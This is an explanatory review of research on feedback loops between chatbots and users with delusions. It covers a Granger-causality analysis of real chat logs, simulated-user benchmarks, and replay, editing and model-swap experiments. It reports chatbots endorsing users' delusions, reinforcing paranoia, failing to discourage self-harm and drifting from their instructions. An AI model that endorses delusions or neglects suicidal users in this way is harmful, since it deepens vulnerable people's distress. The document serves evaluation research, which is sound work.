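The participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, or through media contacts. Their logs contain 390,447 messages, 180,921 from users and 209,526 from chatbots. Many participants believed the chatbot was sentient, or that they had made it sentient, and many held pseudoscientific theories with mystical themes. The analysis represents each message only by a language model's yes/no label for whether the message endorses a delusion.

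### Prediction as evidence of influence

The study relies on Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if the past of the first improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. Chatbots Granger-cause delusional messages from users if an analyst can predict a user's next message better from the user's earlier messages and which replies endorsed a delusion than from the earlier messages alone.

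Granger causality assumes that an effect can't precede its cause, and that the cause contains information about the effect that isn't available elsewhere (*Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network*, 2019). The order of messages in a chat satisfies the first assumption, but an unmeasured common cause can violate the second. In the paper's example, a hidden variable affects X after two steps and Y after four, so X helps to predict Y two steps ahead even if X has no effect on Y.

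*Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) uses the term causal sufficiency for the condition that every common cause has been measured. Without this condition, Granger causality shows only that one series helps predict another. An unmeasured intermediate step is less of a problem than an unmeasured common cause. If a reply changes a user's belief, and that belief changes the user's next message, the reply has affected the message even though nobody measured the belief.

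### How the model works

The model resembles a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) used a two-sided Hawkes process for chats between customers and contact-centre agents, with the same four paths of influence. That process predicts when messages will arrive, whereas Mehta and colleagues predict whether a message will endorse a delusion. *The Bayesian Echo Chamber* (2014) describes a related model of turn-taking that rules out self-influence. Ruling it out would be a mistake here, because a user's habit of repeating a belief could then look like the chatbot's influence.

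Each delusional message counts as an impulse of 1, and every other message counts as 0. For each path, the model keeps a running total of past impulses, *z*, called a latent state. It updates *z* once per turn of the target speaker, the side whose message it is predicting:

new *z* = *e*^(−λ) × (old *z* + new impulses).

On a self-influence path, the new impulse is the label of the speaker's own previous message. On a cross-influence path, it is the number of delusional messages the other side has sent since the speaker's last turn. Each path has its own decay rate λ, which determines how quickly old impulses fade. All four totals reset to 0 at the start of a new conversation.

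Two logistic equations turn the totals into predictions:

log-odds that the user's message is delusional = user's baseline + *β* × *z* (chatbot to user) + *β* × *z* (user to user)

log-odds that the chatbot's message is delusional = chatbot's baseline + *β* × *z* (user to chatbot) + *β* × *z* (chatbot to chatbot).

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. Adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A separate *β* sets the strength of each path's influence. The strengths and baselines can differ between participants, but the four decay rates are the same for everyone.

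For the chatbot's influence on itself, the estimates are *β* = 1.25 and λ = .27, so about 76% of the accumulated influence remains after each turn. One delusional reply adds .95 to the log-odds that the next will be delusional. Two in a row add 1.68 and three add 2.24, because the influence of earlier replies has not fully faded when each new one is added. For an average participant, three delusional replies raise the chance of a fourth from 7% to 42%, even if none of the user's messages is delusional.

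### The test against a one-way model

To test whether the chatbots just echoed their users, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the path from chatbot to user. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the labels, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. Twice the difference gives a chi-squared statistic of 2988.49 with 3 degrees of freedom, one each for the path's average strength, its variation between people and its decay rate. If the smaller model were correct, chance would almost never produce a value that large.

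The statistic is large in large part because there are so many messages. The path affects predictions only for the 180,921 user messages, and it improves the log-likelihood by about .008 for each one. On average, the full model gave each user message's actual label a probability less than 1% higher than the smaller model did. The test is strong evidence that the chatbot's messages contain some extra information about what the user will write next, but not that they contain much.

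Earlier quantitative support for a two-way loop came from the simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini played both sides of 300 ten-turn conversations about a possible slight at work. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. After controlling for each side's own earlier paranoia, the chatbot's paranoia predicted paranoia in the simulated user's next message (coefficient .374), and the simulated user's paranoia predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message (.450). Mehta and colleagues studied real people instead of simulated users but, unlike Dohnány and colleagues, could not choose how the chatbot behaved.

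### What one delusional message does

The decay rates are easier to read as half-lives (ln 2/λ), the number of the target speaker's turns it takes for an influence to halve. The last four columns below, calculated from the published estimates, show how much one delusional message adds to the log-odds at later turns of the target speaker.

| Path | *β* | Half-life (turns) | Next turn | Third turn | Fifth turn | All later turns |
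|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | .46 | 1.25 | .06 | .00 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | .81 | .53 | .09 | .02 | .9 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | .95 | .56 | .32 | 4.0 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | .76 | .42 | .24 | 3.0 |

Mehta and colleagues emphasise that users have a strong but short-lived influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. At the next turn, the user's influence is 1.25 and the chatbot's is .53, a ratio of 2.4. The model's coefficients are larger, at 5.68 for the user and 1.25 for the chatbot, a ratio of about 4.5, but the model applies the decay once before the first reply, so no message receives the full 5.68. For an average participant, one delusional user message raises the chance that the reply is delusional from 7% to 21%, while one delusional reply raises the chance that the user's next message is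 delusional from 5% to 8%.

The chatbot's influence lasts longer than the user's, but both half-lives are shorter than one turn. The two influences are equal at about 2.3 turns, so the chatbot's is larger from the third turn onwards. By then, it adds only .09 to the log-odds, which raises an average user's chance of a delusional message from 4.8% to 5.3%. Added up over all later turns, the user's message still has the greater direct effect, 1.6 against .9. Self-influence is much larger than either of these cross-influences, adding up to 4.0 for the chatbot and 3.0 for the user.

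The comparison between the two cross-influences also depends on an estimate that changed greatly between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, with the same numbers of labelled messages, the user-to-chatbot coefficient was 2.57 (95% confidence interval −3.16 to 8.31). The current interval is 4.35 to 7.01. By the same arithmetic, the earlier estimates give totals of about .8 for the user's influence on the chatbot and .9 for the chatbot's influence on the user, which reverses the order. The estimates for the other three paths barely changed.

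A long run of messages can also have a larger effect than a single message suggests. The next table gives the chance that an average participant's next exchange contains a delusional message after a long stretch in which one side, both or neither endorsed a delusion in every message.

| Who has been endorsing the delusion | Chatbot's next message is delusional | User's next message is delusional |
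|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7% | 5% |
| Only the user | 28% | 51% |
| Only the chatbot | 81% | 11% |
| Both | 96% | 72% |

If the estimates are causal, a chatbot that keeps endorsing a delusion has little effect on a user who has not expressed one, but makes a user who has been expressing one considerably more likely to continue. The chatbot also tends to keep endorsing the delusion after the user has stopped expressing it.

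### Influence as it accumulated in the logs

The amount of influence in the actual conversations depends on how often each side sent delusional messages as well as on the effect of each message. Mehta and colleagues therefore calculated *β* × *z* at every message and averaged it. The chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.09 log-odds, while the other three paths averaged between .24 and .39.

On this measure, the chatbot influences the user more than the user influences the chatbot, mostly because chatbots sent more delusional messages. One chatbot message has a smaller total effect (.9) than one user message (1.6), but chatbots sent 59,822 delusional messages, or .33 for every user message, while users sent 27,677, or .13 for every chatbot message. Multiplying each rate by its total effect gives an average influence of roughly .30 for chatbots and .21 for users. Chatbots may have endorsed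 delusions more often partly because their replies were longer.

Accumulated influence can last much longer than the half-lives suggest, because new delusional messages keep renewing it. In the earlier version of the paper, the chatbot's self-influence stayed correlated with its own past level for 17 of its messages, compared with 9 messages for the user's self-influence, 8 for the chatbot's influence on the user and 5 for the user's influence on the chatbot. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, self-influence multiplied the odds of a delusion by more than seven. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

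They also warn that making chatbots more consistent with their own earlier messages, as much current research tries to do, could do harm once a conversation has gone wrong. They argue that the chatbot's effect on itself keeps delusional content in the conversation, where it can go on influencing the user. This is their reply to the objection that the chatbot's effect on itself matters less than its effect on people.

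### Self-influence or a lasting topic?

A topic that persists through a conversation could produce the same flywheel pattern. For example, a participant might discuss a delusional theory in half of their conversations and ordinary matters in the rest, with a chatbot whose earlier messages have no effect on its later ones. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion in 50% of its messages about the theory and 7% of the others, its overall rate would be 28.5%, almost exactly the rate in the logs.

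In this example, 45% of replies that follow a delusional reply are delusional, compared with 22% of those that follow an ordinary one. This is because a delusional reply usually means the conversation is about the theory. The difference is 1.05 in log-odds, slightly more than the .95 that the study's estimates imply for the chatbot's self-influence at the next turn. The comparison is rough because the study's model also uses the user's messages and the rest of the history, but it shows that a common cause could account for an effect of this size.

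The study's model can't fully separate the effect of a lasting topic from self-influence, because it gives each participant a single baseline for all their conversations. A mood that lasts all evening could inflate the estimate of the user's self-influence in the same way.

A fixed topic explains the cross-influences less convincingly. If the chatbot's messages predicted the user's only because both reflected the topic, they should keep predicting them for as long as the topic lasted. But the estimated cross-influences mostly disappear within two turns. A common cause that lasts only a few messages, such as a brief digression into the theory, could produce this pattern.

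The labelling could also bias the estimates of mutual influence, because the labeller reads the three messages before the one being labelled. When the two sides alternate, the three messages before a user message include the chatbot's last two, which account for about 82% of its estimated influence on the user. In the reverse case, the user's last two messages account for about 95% of the user's estimated influence on the chatbot. If the earlier messages affect the labels, the resulting error would therefore fall mainly on the estimates of how each side influences the other.

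Finding the same pattern in many people would not establish influence. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) shows that a relation can hold in every setting and still come from a stable common cause. Its method for telling influence from a common cause needs a sufficiently large intervention on the path in question, in at least one setting but fewer than half of them, and Mehta and colleagues had no such intervention.

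A change of model could be a natural experiment, since it alters the chatbot but not the user. In the case Pierre and colleagues reported, the woman had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by her second episode. She found the new model "much harder to manipulate", but her delusions returned anyway. One case can't show that the chatbot made no difference, especially since her medication and sleep had also changed. Data from many users who switched models at a time they did not choose would be more informative.

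### What the yes/no labels leave out

A reply that disputes a delusion and a reply about train times both count as 0, so the model cannot represent a correction that reduces a user's delusional messages. Its chatbot-to-user coefficient compares endorsements with a mixture of neutral and sceptical replies. The coefficient therefore overstates the harm of endorsement relative to a neutral reply if scepticism reduces delusional messages, and understates it if scepticism increases them. Mehta and colleagues cite evidence that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so both possibilities are plausible.

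The labels also don't record how strongly a user holds a belief. A user who moves from tentative suspicion to complete certainty may have every message labelled "yes", and the model will show no change. This matters because the study also suggests that chatbots could turn harmless odd beliefs into clinical delusions by increasing conviction and preoccupation. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier research in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher for delusional ideas than the average patient hospitalised with psychotic symptoms. The patients differed from the healthy adults in distress, preoccupation and conviction. Frequent endorsement may indicate preoccupation, but the labels don't measure conviction or distress.

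The model also resets influence between conversations, though a user who ends one chat convinced of a plot may well begin the next still convinced. The model would omit that carry-over or count it as part of the user's baseline, as random intercepts do with early influence. The chatbot's lasting influence could therefore be larger than the half-life of .81 turns suggests.

### Nineteen people, mostly using one model

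Everyone in the sample had experienced delusions, and many had joined a group for people who blame chatbots for harm. People had little reason to take part if their chatbot had endorsed a strange idea without affecting them, or had talked them out of one. The estimates therefore describe conversations that went badly. They can't show how often such conversations occur, and they may overstate the cross-influences in ordinary use.

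Ten participants mainly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared how several models respond to delusional beliefs as a conversation grows to 116 turns. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o was among the models with the highest risk and lowest safety scores. The chatbot's influence on itself and its response to users may therefore be weaker in newer models, so evaluators would need to estimate both again.

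The sample also limits what the study can show about susceptibility. Mehta and colleagues were surprised that the strength of the chatbot's influence varied less between participants (a standard deviation of .62) than that of the user's influence (2.39). They advise caution because 19 people provide little information about variation. Dividing each standard deviation by its average coefficient makes the finding much less surprising. This gives .50 for the chatbot's influence on users and .42 for users' influence on the chatbot, so in relative terms users differed at least as much in their response to the chatbot as chatbots did in their response to users.

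### What the result means for the two accounts

The study is evidence against the simplest version of the rival account, in which the user's own earlier messages explain everything that the chatbot's messages seem to predict. It also gives some reason to doubt that the chatbot only echoes the user, because the chatbot's own earlier messages had a larger total effect on its later ones than the user's messages did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the effect of a lasting topic could be mistaken for self-influence more easily than for any other kind. It also has to be reconciled with the finding by Lu and colleagues that a model's persona in each reply depends mostly on the latest user message.

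A more careful version of the rival account is still possible, because a hidden cause such as lost sleep could produce the same predictions. Mehta and colleagues accept that unmeasured common causes and a wrongly specified model could both mislead them. They argue that the decisive experiment would be unethical, and that evidence about the order of events is stronger than correlations that ignore it. These are fair reasons for doing the study, but they don't show that the path from chatbot to user is causal. In their online summary, they describe the evidence as "consistent with feedback loops", which is more cautious than the paper's statement that the results support the hypothesis that chatbots influenced the people in the sample.

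If the estimates are roughly right, they support the account in which chatbots amplify delusions more than the one in which they create them. Sustained endorsement by the chatbot raises the chance of a delusional message by 6 percentage points in a user who has not been expressing a delusion, and by 21 points in one who has. The user's own earlier messages matter more in both accounts. The interview published by Harvard University describes another role, the "co-author", in which a chatbot encourages risky actions through a developing story. The self-influence estimates fit this role reasonably well, but the yes/no labels don't record the story or the actions.

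The study does not test how the delusions began. With no earlier delusional messages in a conversation, an estimated 7% of the chatbot's messages and 5% of the user's would endorse a delusion. This difference does not show that the chatbot started the delusions, because the confidence intervals overlap, the chatbot's messages are longer, and a user may have hinted at the idea first in words that were not labeled as delusional. There is also a third possibility. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a review of mechanisms and clinical risks, considers it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, and that this use then makes their condition worse.

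Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after sending a harmful message. Most current evaluations present a chatbot with a simulated delusional user and score its response, which mainly tests the user's influence on the chatbot. A recovery test would start with a delusional reply from the chatbot already in the transcript. An evaluator could change that reply while keeping the topic and the user's messages the same, which would also help determine whether the chatbot's earlier messages influence its later ones.

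## Experiments that fix, replay or steer one side

A recovery test starts from a transcript that the evaluator has altered. In branching, the evaluator copies a conversation up to any point and generates several continuations with one thing changed between them.

Several experimental designs depend on this ability to copy the assistant.

| Design | What the evaluator does | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
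| Scripted user | Sends prewritten messages, whatever the assistant replies | The assistant's response to a given series of messages |
| Replay | Sends a real user's messages from an old chat log | The same, with messages a person actually wrote |
| Branching | Changes one message and generates many continuations of each version | The effect of that message |
| Editing | Rewrites or deletes the assistant's earlier replies and keeps the user's messages | The assistant's self-influence |
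| Model swap | Has a second model take over partway through | Whether drift persists in the text or depends on the model |

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 structured 12-turn scenarios in which a user's delusion develops in stages. If every model receives the same messages, differences between models can't come from differences between users.

### Direct and total effects

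A scripted user doesn't react to the assistant, so a scripted test misses any effect a message has through the user's reactions. One pair in the actor-partner example has self-influence of .8 on both sides, *p* = .2 and *q* = .3, so its disturbances grow. Suppose the user in this pair asks whether colleagues left them out of lunch on purpose, and in one of two branches the assistant's first reply is 1 point more certain that they did. The table shows how much higher the later scores are in that branch.

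| | User reacts | Fixed script |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's first reply | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| User's next message | .20 | 0 |
| Assistant's second reply | .8 × 1 + .3 × .20 = .86 | .8 × 1 + .3 × 0 = .80 |
| Assistant's reply ten exchanges after the first | .94 | .11 |

The direct effect of the first reply on the second is .80 when the user's message is held fixed. The total effect is .86, because the first reply also made the user more certain, and the user's next message then influenced the second reply. The difference of .06 is *p* × *q*.

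A fixed script sets *p* to 0, so the product *pq* is also 0 and the two sides can't amplify each other, however sycophantic the assistant is. The resulting distortion seems small after two exchanges, but after ten more, a lasting disturbance looks as if it has nearly disappeared. If the assistant becomes more extreme in a scripted test, the cause is either the script's own escalation or the assistant's self-influence.

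Measuring direct effects is still useful. A developer who wants to know whether a model builds on its own mistakes needs to keep the user's messages the same, or the result will also include the effect of the user's reactions.

### Replaying real conversations

Prewritten messages may not resemble anything a user would send. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real messages from 18 of the 19 people whose logs Mehta and colleagues analysed. The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages and had newer models reply to each user message. A judge model scored each reply, but the conversation history for the next test contained the original chatbot's reply instead.

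The models therefore never had to build on their own earlier replies. The design measures how a model handles a conversation that another model has already led astray. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the newer model might never have reached that point itself.

The original replies showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Not all of this difference comes from the newer model. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers reran it, its rate was only 50.3%. They had picked these stretches because the chatbot had behaved badly, and a second attempt by the same model will often turn out better. The rerun also lacked any system prompt or memories that the original chatbot had. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the GPT-4o rerun, and the drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is still a large improvement.

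Replay can also show whether a longer history matters. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Since the added messages came from both sides, the result doesn't show whether the user's messages or the chatbot's caused the increase.

### Editing the assistant's earlier replies

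An evaluator can change only the assistant's part of the history. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using tasks that a simulated user had revealed piece by piece. In finished conversations, they replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations and five models, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

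That small average combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. Scores rose by .223 on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by .133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful code. Shorter histories don't explain the gains, because in a subset of 264 conversations, the improvement was .069 with a one-word replacement and .068 when the researchers repeated the word to match the original length.

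They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. After each replacement, the model answered the recorded user messages again. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the final score, 10.8% lowered it and 57.6% made no difference. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation hardly mattered.

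These conversations had gone badly, so rerunning them unedited would probably have improved some of them, as it did with GPT-4o. To check this, Li and colleagues reran 40 conversations with one model, both with and without the edits, and the edited versions scored .085 higher on average than the unedited ones. Results varied between runs even though the researchers had used the setting meant to minimise randomness. When they repeated 60 of the most influential edits twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. Any branching experiment therefore needs an unedited branch and several runs of each version.

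Assistants can also carry over details from their earlier replies that no longer fit the request. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using one method of mapping data and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model copied a setting from the old method and introduced a bug when its earlier reply was in the context, but wrote correct code when that reply was left out. Across real chats, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often preserved or improved the quality of the next reply.

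Neither study measured stance or delusion, but the same method could help separate self-influence from the effect of a lasting topic in the delusion logs. By Mehta and colleagues' estimates, one delusional reply raises the chance that the next is delusional from 7% to about 16% for an average participant, if nothing else in the conversation has been delusional. Replacing that reply with a neutral one of similar length should bring the chance back to about 7% if self-influence is responsible, but leave it near 16% if the topic is.

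Editing an assistant's reply in a recorded conversation can't remove everything the original reply caused. If the user answered "Yes, exactly, they planned it", that message keeps the deleted claim in the conversation and no longer fits the reply before it. Li and colleagues point out that their results apply only to the recorded user messages. An evaluator could start by editing replies that the user's next message doesn't refer to.

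### Swapping the model partway through

An assistant's drift may come from the accumulated text, the model's own tendencies, or both. Replacing the model while keeping the text helps to separate these causes. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), one model answers the first part of a conversation and another answers the rest, while the user's messages stay identical.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested nine models in every ordered pair, with the second model taking over for the final turn. On a conversational question-answering test, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored about .04 lower when it took over from GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano scored about .04 higher when it took over from Gemini 3. Swaps between versions of GPT-5 made almost no difference. The effect of a swap therefore depends on both the model that wrote the history and the model that continues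 it.

A full test of drift would have two models each reply to their own history and to the other's. *DelusionEval* ran part of this test by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 the same histories, mostly written by GPT-4o. The two models behaved very differently, so the history alone doesn't determine the reply. But the paper didn't test GPT-5.4 on histories it had written itself, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5.4's 15.6% figure was due to GPT-4o's words.

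### Steering the user and the assistant at once

Liscio and colleagues influenced both sides of the same conversation. They used ten scenarios, each involving a conflict between two respectable values. In five, self-direction conflicted with security, as in deciding whether to leave a stable job for a freer but less predictable one. In the other five, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) conflicted with power, as in deciding whether to spend a limited budget on the whole organisation or on one's own department.

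There were seven conditions. In one, neither side favoured a value. In two, only the simulated user did, once for each value. In two, both sides favoured the same value, and in the last two they favoured opposite ones. The researchers steered the assistant in four ways:

- a standing instruction in the system prompt
- a system prompt with reminders whenever a judge model noticed drift
- a fixed push to the model's internal activations
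- a push that weakened when the activations already pointed the right way.

With three assistant models, this makes 3 × 10 × (3 + 4 × 4) = 570 configurations. The researchers ran each one five times, with ten assistant replies per conversation.

*V*(*t*) is the score for reply *t*, the difference between the two values in the model's activations. Two numbers summarise a conversation:

average effect = [*V*(1) + *V*(2) + … + *V*(10)] / 10

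net drift = *V*(10) − *V*(1).

Without steering, all three models leaned towards self-direction over security and universalism over power. If *V* is positive for these favoured values, the average effect was positive in 39 of the 48 comparisons where the user and assistant pulled in opposite directions. It made little difference which of them pulled towards the favoured value. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own leaning usually determines which side prevails.

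The measure makes this result more likely because the "average effect" is an average position, which is positive even without steering because of the model's leaning. Suppose the unsteered average is +.5, the assistant's instruction adds .3 towards self-direction, and the user's pressure towards security subtracts .6. The average is then +.2, which counts as a win for the assistant's side, although the user's effect was twice as large. The 39 cases show that opposing pressures rarely overcame the model's leaning, but they don't show which side had more influence. An evaluator would need to subtract the unsteered average to find that out.

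Comparing the conditions better shows which side caused a shift. In the scenarios about power, the average reversed when only the simulated user favoured a value. The researchers chose the user's instruction, so the user caused this shift. For two of the three models, also steering the assistant in the same direction added little.

The averages also hide effects that fade. When Qwen3-14B had a system prompt favouring self-direction and the user favoured security, its score was 2.10 in the first reply, fell to between .1 and .4 by the second, and stayed there. The net drift was −1.96. If the last nine replies averaged .25, the overall average would be about .44, and the first reply would account for nearly half of it. The user's influence probably explains some of the fall, because the user's first message was the same in every condition and the user began favouring security only in the second.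 But this model also drifted the same way when neither side favoured a value.

In other cases the effect reversed. When both sides favoured power, Llama-3.1-8B moved towards it for three or four replies. When only a system prompt steered it, the model favoured universalism again by the seventh reply, so the steering would have looked successful in a test that stopped after three.

The effects of steering through activations faded less, but this method sometimes made the model incoherent. When the researchers steered Qwen3-14B towards security at a fixed strength, its coherence score fell from about 84 out of 100 to 25 or lower, and it produced repetitive loops. Evaluators should therefore check that the text still makes sense before treating a steady score as a sign of stability.

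The simulated user, a language model called Gemma 4, read each reply before writing its next message. The researchers fixed its instructions but let its messages vary. Their comparisons therefore give the total effects of the instructions, including any changes in the simulated user's messages. They scored only the assistant, so the results don't show how much the simulated user changed. To isolate the direct effect of steering the assistant, they could save the user's messages from a steered conversation and replay them to an unsteered copy of the assistant.

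### Simulated users who agree to be led

The simulation by Dohnány and colleagues scored both the simulated user and the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user, a worker, asking whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. The users started with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. The simulation ran each pairing of paranoia level and persona ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

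GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot and also rated the paranoia, so the mutual influence reported in the previous section could partly reflect a quirk of that model. The chatbot was also instructed to adopt its personas, so the simulation can't show that an ordinary assistant would come to behave the same way, only that a loop can arise between two copies of a model with these instructions. Dohnány and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and accept that it reveals little about how people think.

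Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech created in 2025, also uses a simulated user. According to Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, it runs 30 conversations of 20 exchanges, each from a different opening message. The open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who is curious about unusual theories. Another model grades each of the assistant's replies for behaviours such as pushback, sycophancy and delusion reinforcement.

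The seeker's instructions largely determine how susceptible it is. Kimi K2 plays the seeker under instructions to let itself be drawn into delusional thinking but not to start it ("just willingly led"). In some conversations, it must also play someone in the early stages of mania or someone easily seduced by conspiracies. The benchmark therefore tests how an assistant responds to a user whose *p* is high by design, and it can't be used to estimate how susceptible real users are.

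Kirgis and colleagues used the same simulated user to audit ChatGPT. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with 14 of the opening messages, both on the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that researchers normally use. For the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two people graded each reply, and the researchers averaged the number of harmful behaviours per reply, weighted by severity.

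| | Programming interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 |

GPT-5 did better in both settings, but by very different margins. The study also casts doubt on whether evaluators can copy a commercial assistant. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October, the balance had reversed, though the model's name was the same. An evaluator who ran one branch in August and the other in October might have mistaken this change for the effect of a message. All branches should use a fixed version of the model, or at least run at the same time and in random order.

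### How far simulated users resemble people

In one of the audit's conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting as it reported being in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital. Its instructions did not allow it to end the conversation. A real user might have stopped writing after taking the advice, or closed the window because they disliked it. The simulation therefore produces later exchanges that many real conversations would never reach.

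The choice of character also matters, and a ranking of assistants based on one character may not hold for another. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users.

Studies that compare simulated users with real ones give mixed results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 tasks with AI agents, then compared these people with 31 simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

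*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) explains that simulated conversations may each look realistic but lack the variety of real ones as a set, which judges can miss because they usually read them one at a time. The study compared simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations across 16 kinds of use and found that the simulated users missed some behaviours specific to each kind. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants.

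These conclusions are compatible, because a simulator can be good enough to rank assistants on ordinary tasks and still misrepresent how people behave. Estimating *p* with simulated users requires that they change their beliefs as people do, but none of the three studies was designed to test this. The *PRISM-X* experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since its simulated users responded to feedback differently from the people they imitated.

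An overly cooperative simulated user may accept an assistant's claims too readily, which would make *p* too high. It may also put less pressure on the assistant than a frustrated person would, so the test could miss drift that persistent users cause. If a simulation overstates one cross-influence and understates the other, their product could be roughly right by accident.

Findings from simulated users are most reliable when they concern the assistant. If a model endorses a delusion after a series of messages, it did so regardless of who wrote them, though how often this happens in practice depends on how often people write such messages. The same applies to tests that edit the assistant's replies to measure its influence on itself. Liscio and colleagues' finding that early effects can fade also concerns the assistant, but how quickly they fade may depend on the user. Comparisons between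 assistants are more reliable if they hold across several simulated characters and in replays of real messages. Estimates of how strongly assistants influence users, or how often the two escalate together, need evidence from people.

Chat logs can provide a partial check on a user simulator. An evaluator can give the simulator the first half of a real conversation, have it write the user's next message many times, and compare the results with what the person wrote. Over many conversations, this would show whether the simulator is too agreeable or too quick to adopt a belief. But each log contains the person's response to only one reply, not what they would have written after a different one, so a simulator could pass this check and still exaggerate the assistant's influence. Testing for that would require randomly assigning different replies to real users.

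## What makes the assistant drift

Most evidence about drift in assistants comes from conversations with simulated users or between two models, where researchers control what the assistant reads. It suggests that assistants drift because of their own earlier replies, the user's latest message, and information that a product stores about the user. Findings differ on which matters most. In tests with simulated users, the latest message strongly predicts the assistant's next reply, but in the chat logs of people with delusions, the chatbot's own earlier replies have the largest influence.

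### From eight rounds to long coding sessions

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots system prompts and had them talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both far older than today's assistants, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attributed this partly to attention decay, meaning the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work in which models stopped following users' constraints and returned to their default style. Attention decay helps explain why instructions weaken, but not whether the user's words or the assistant's own guide its replies instead.

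*ContextEcho* (2026) gave 23 models transcripts of long coding sessions and, for comparison, filler text. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. Compacting the history to save space did not reliably reverse the drift, but a single anchoring message largely restored the usual tone. The models had not written the sessions they read, so the study shows that accumulated text can shift a model, but it does not show that a model's own text does.

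### The assistant's own earlier text

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns with no human user. Each model debated either a copy of itself (self-play) or a different model (mixed play). Ko and Geiping then converted each reply into an embedding and compared where the conversations ended.

Self-play debates began alike, but each model moved towards its own characteristic region, which the researchers call an attractor. To score a model's separation, they divide the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final replies. They treat any score above 1 as separation, but their formula can't give a score below 1, and two completely overlapping groups with equal spread would score 2. The eight models scored between 1.5 and 4.1,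 with four below 2. The better evidence is that repeated runs ended in similar regions and that models still separated when they had neutral roles instead of opposing ones.

In mixed play, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner:

pull = (*m* − *s*) · (*r* − *s*) / ‖*r* − *s*‖²,

where *m* is the model's final reply with this partner, *s* is its final reply in self-play, and *r* is the partner's final reply in self-play. A pull of 0 means no movement towards the partner's endpoint, and 1 means that the model moved the whole distance in that direction. The average was .266 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and .665 for GPT-4.1 nano, so susceptibility to a partner seems to vary greatly between models.

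Chance alone can produce some of this pull. Suppose a model's debates usually end at (0, 0), but its one self-play run happened to end at (0, 3), and the partner's ended at (4, 0). If the model then returns to (0, 0), uninfluenced by the partner, its pull is 9/25, or .36. An evaluator can measure this effect by calculating the pull for a second self-play run, and then subtract it.

Self-play also does not isolate self-influence, because each copy reads the other's replies as well as its own. It shows the position a model reaches when it talks to a copy of itself, which need not be extreme. With neutral roles, the models settled at different stances, and Grok 4.1 supported the debated statements more than Claude Haiku did, but they did not grow steadily more extreme.

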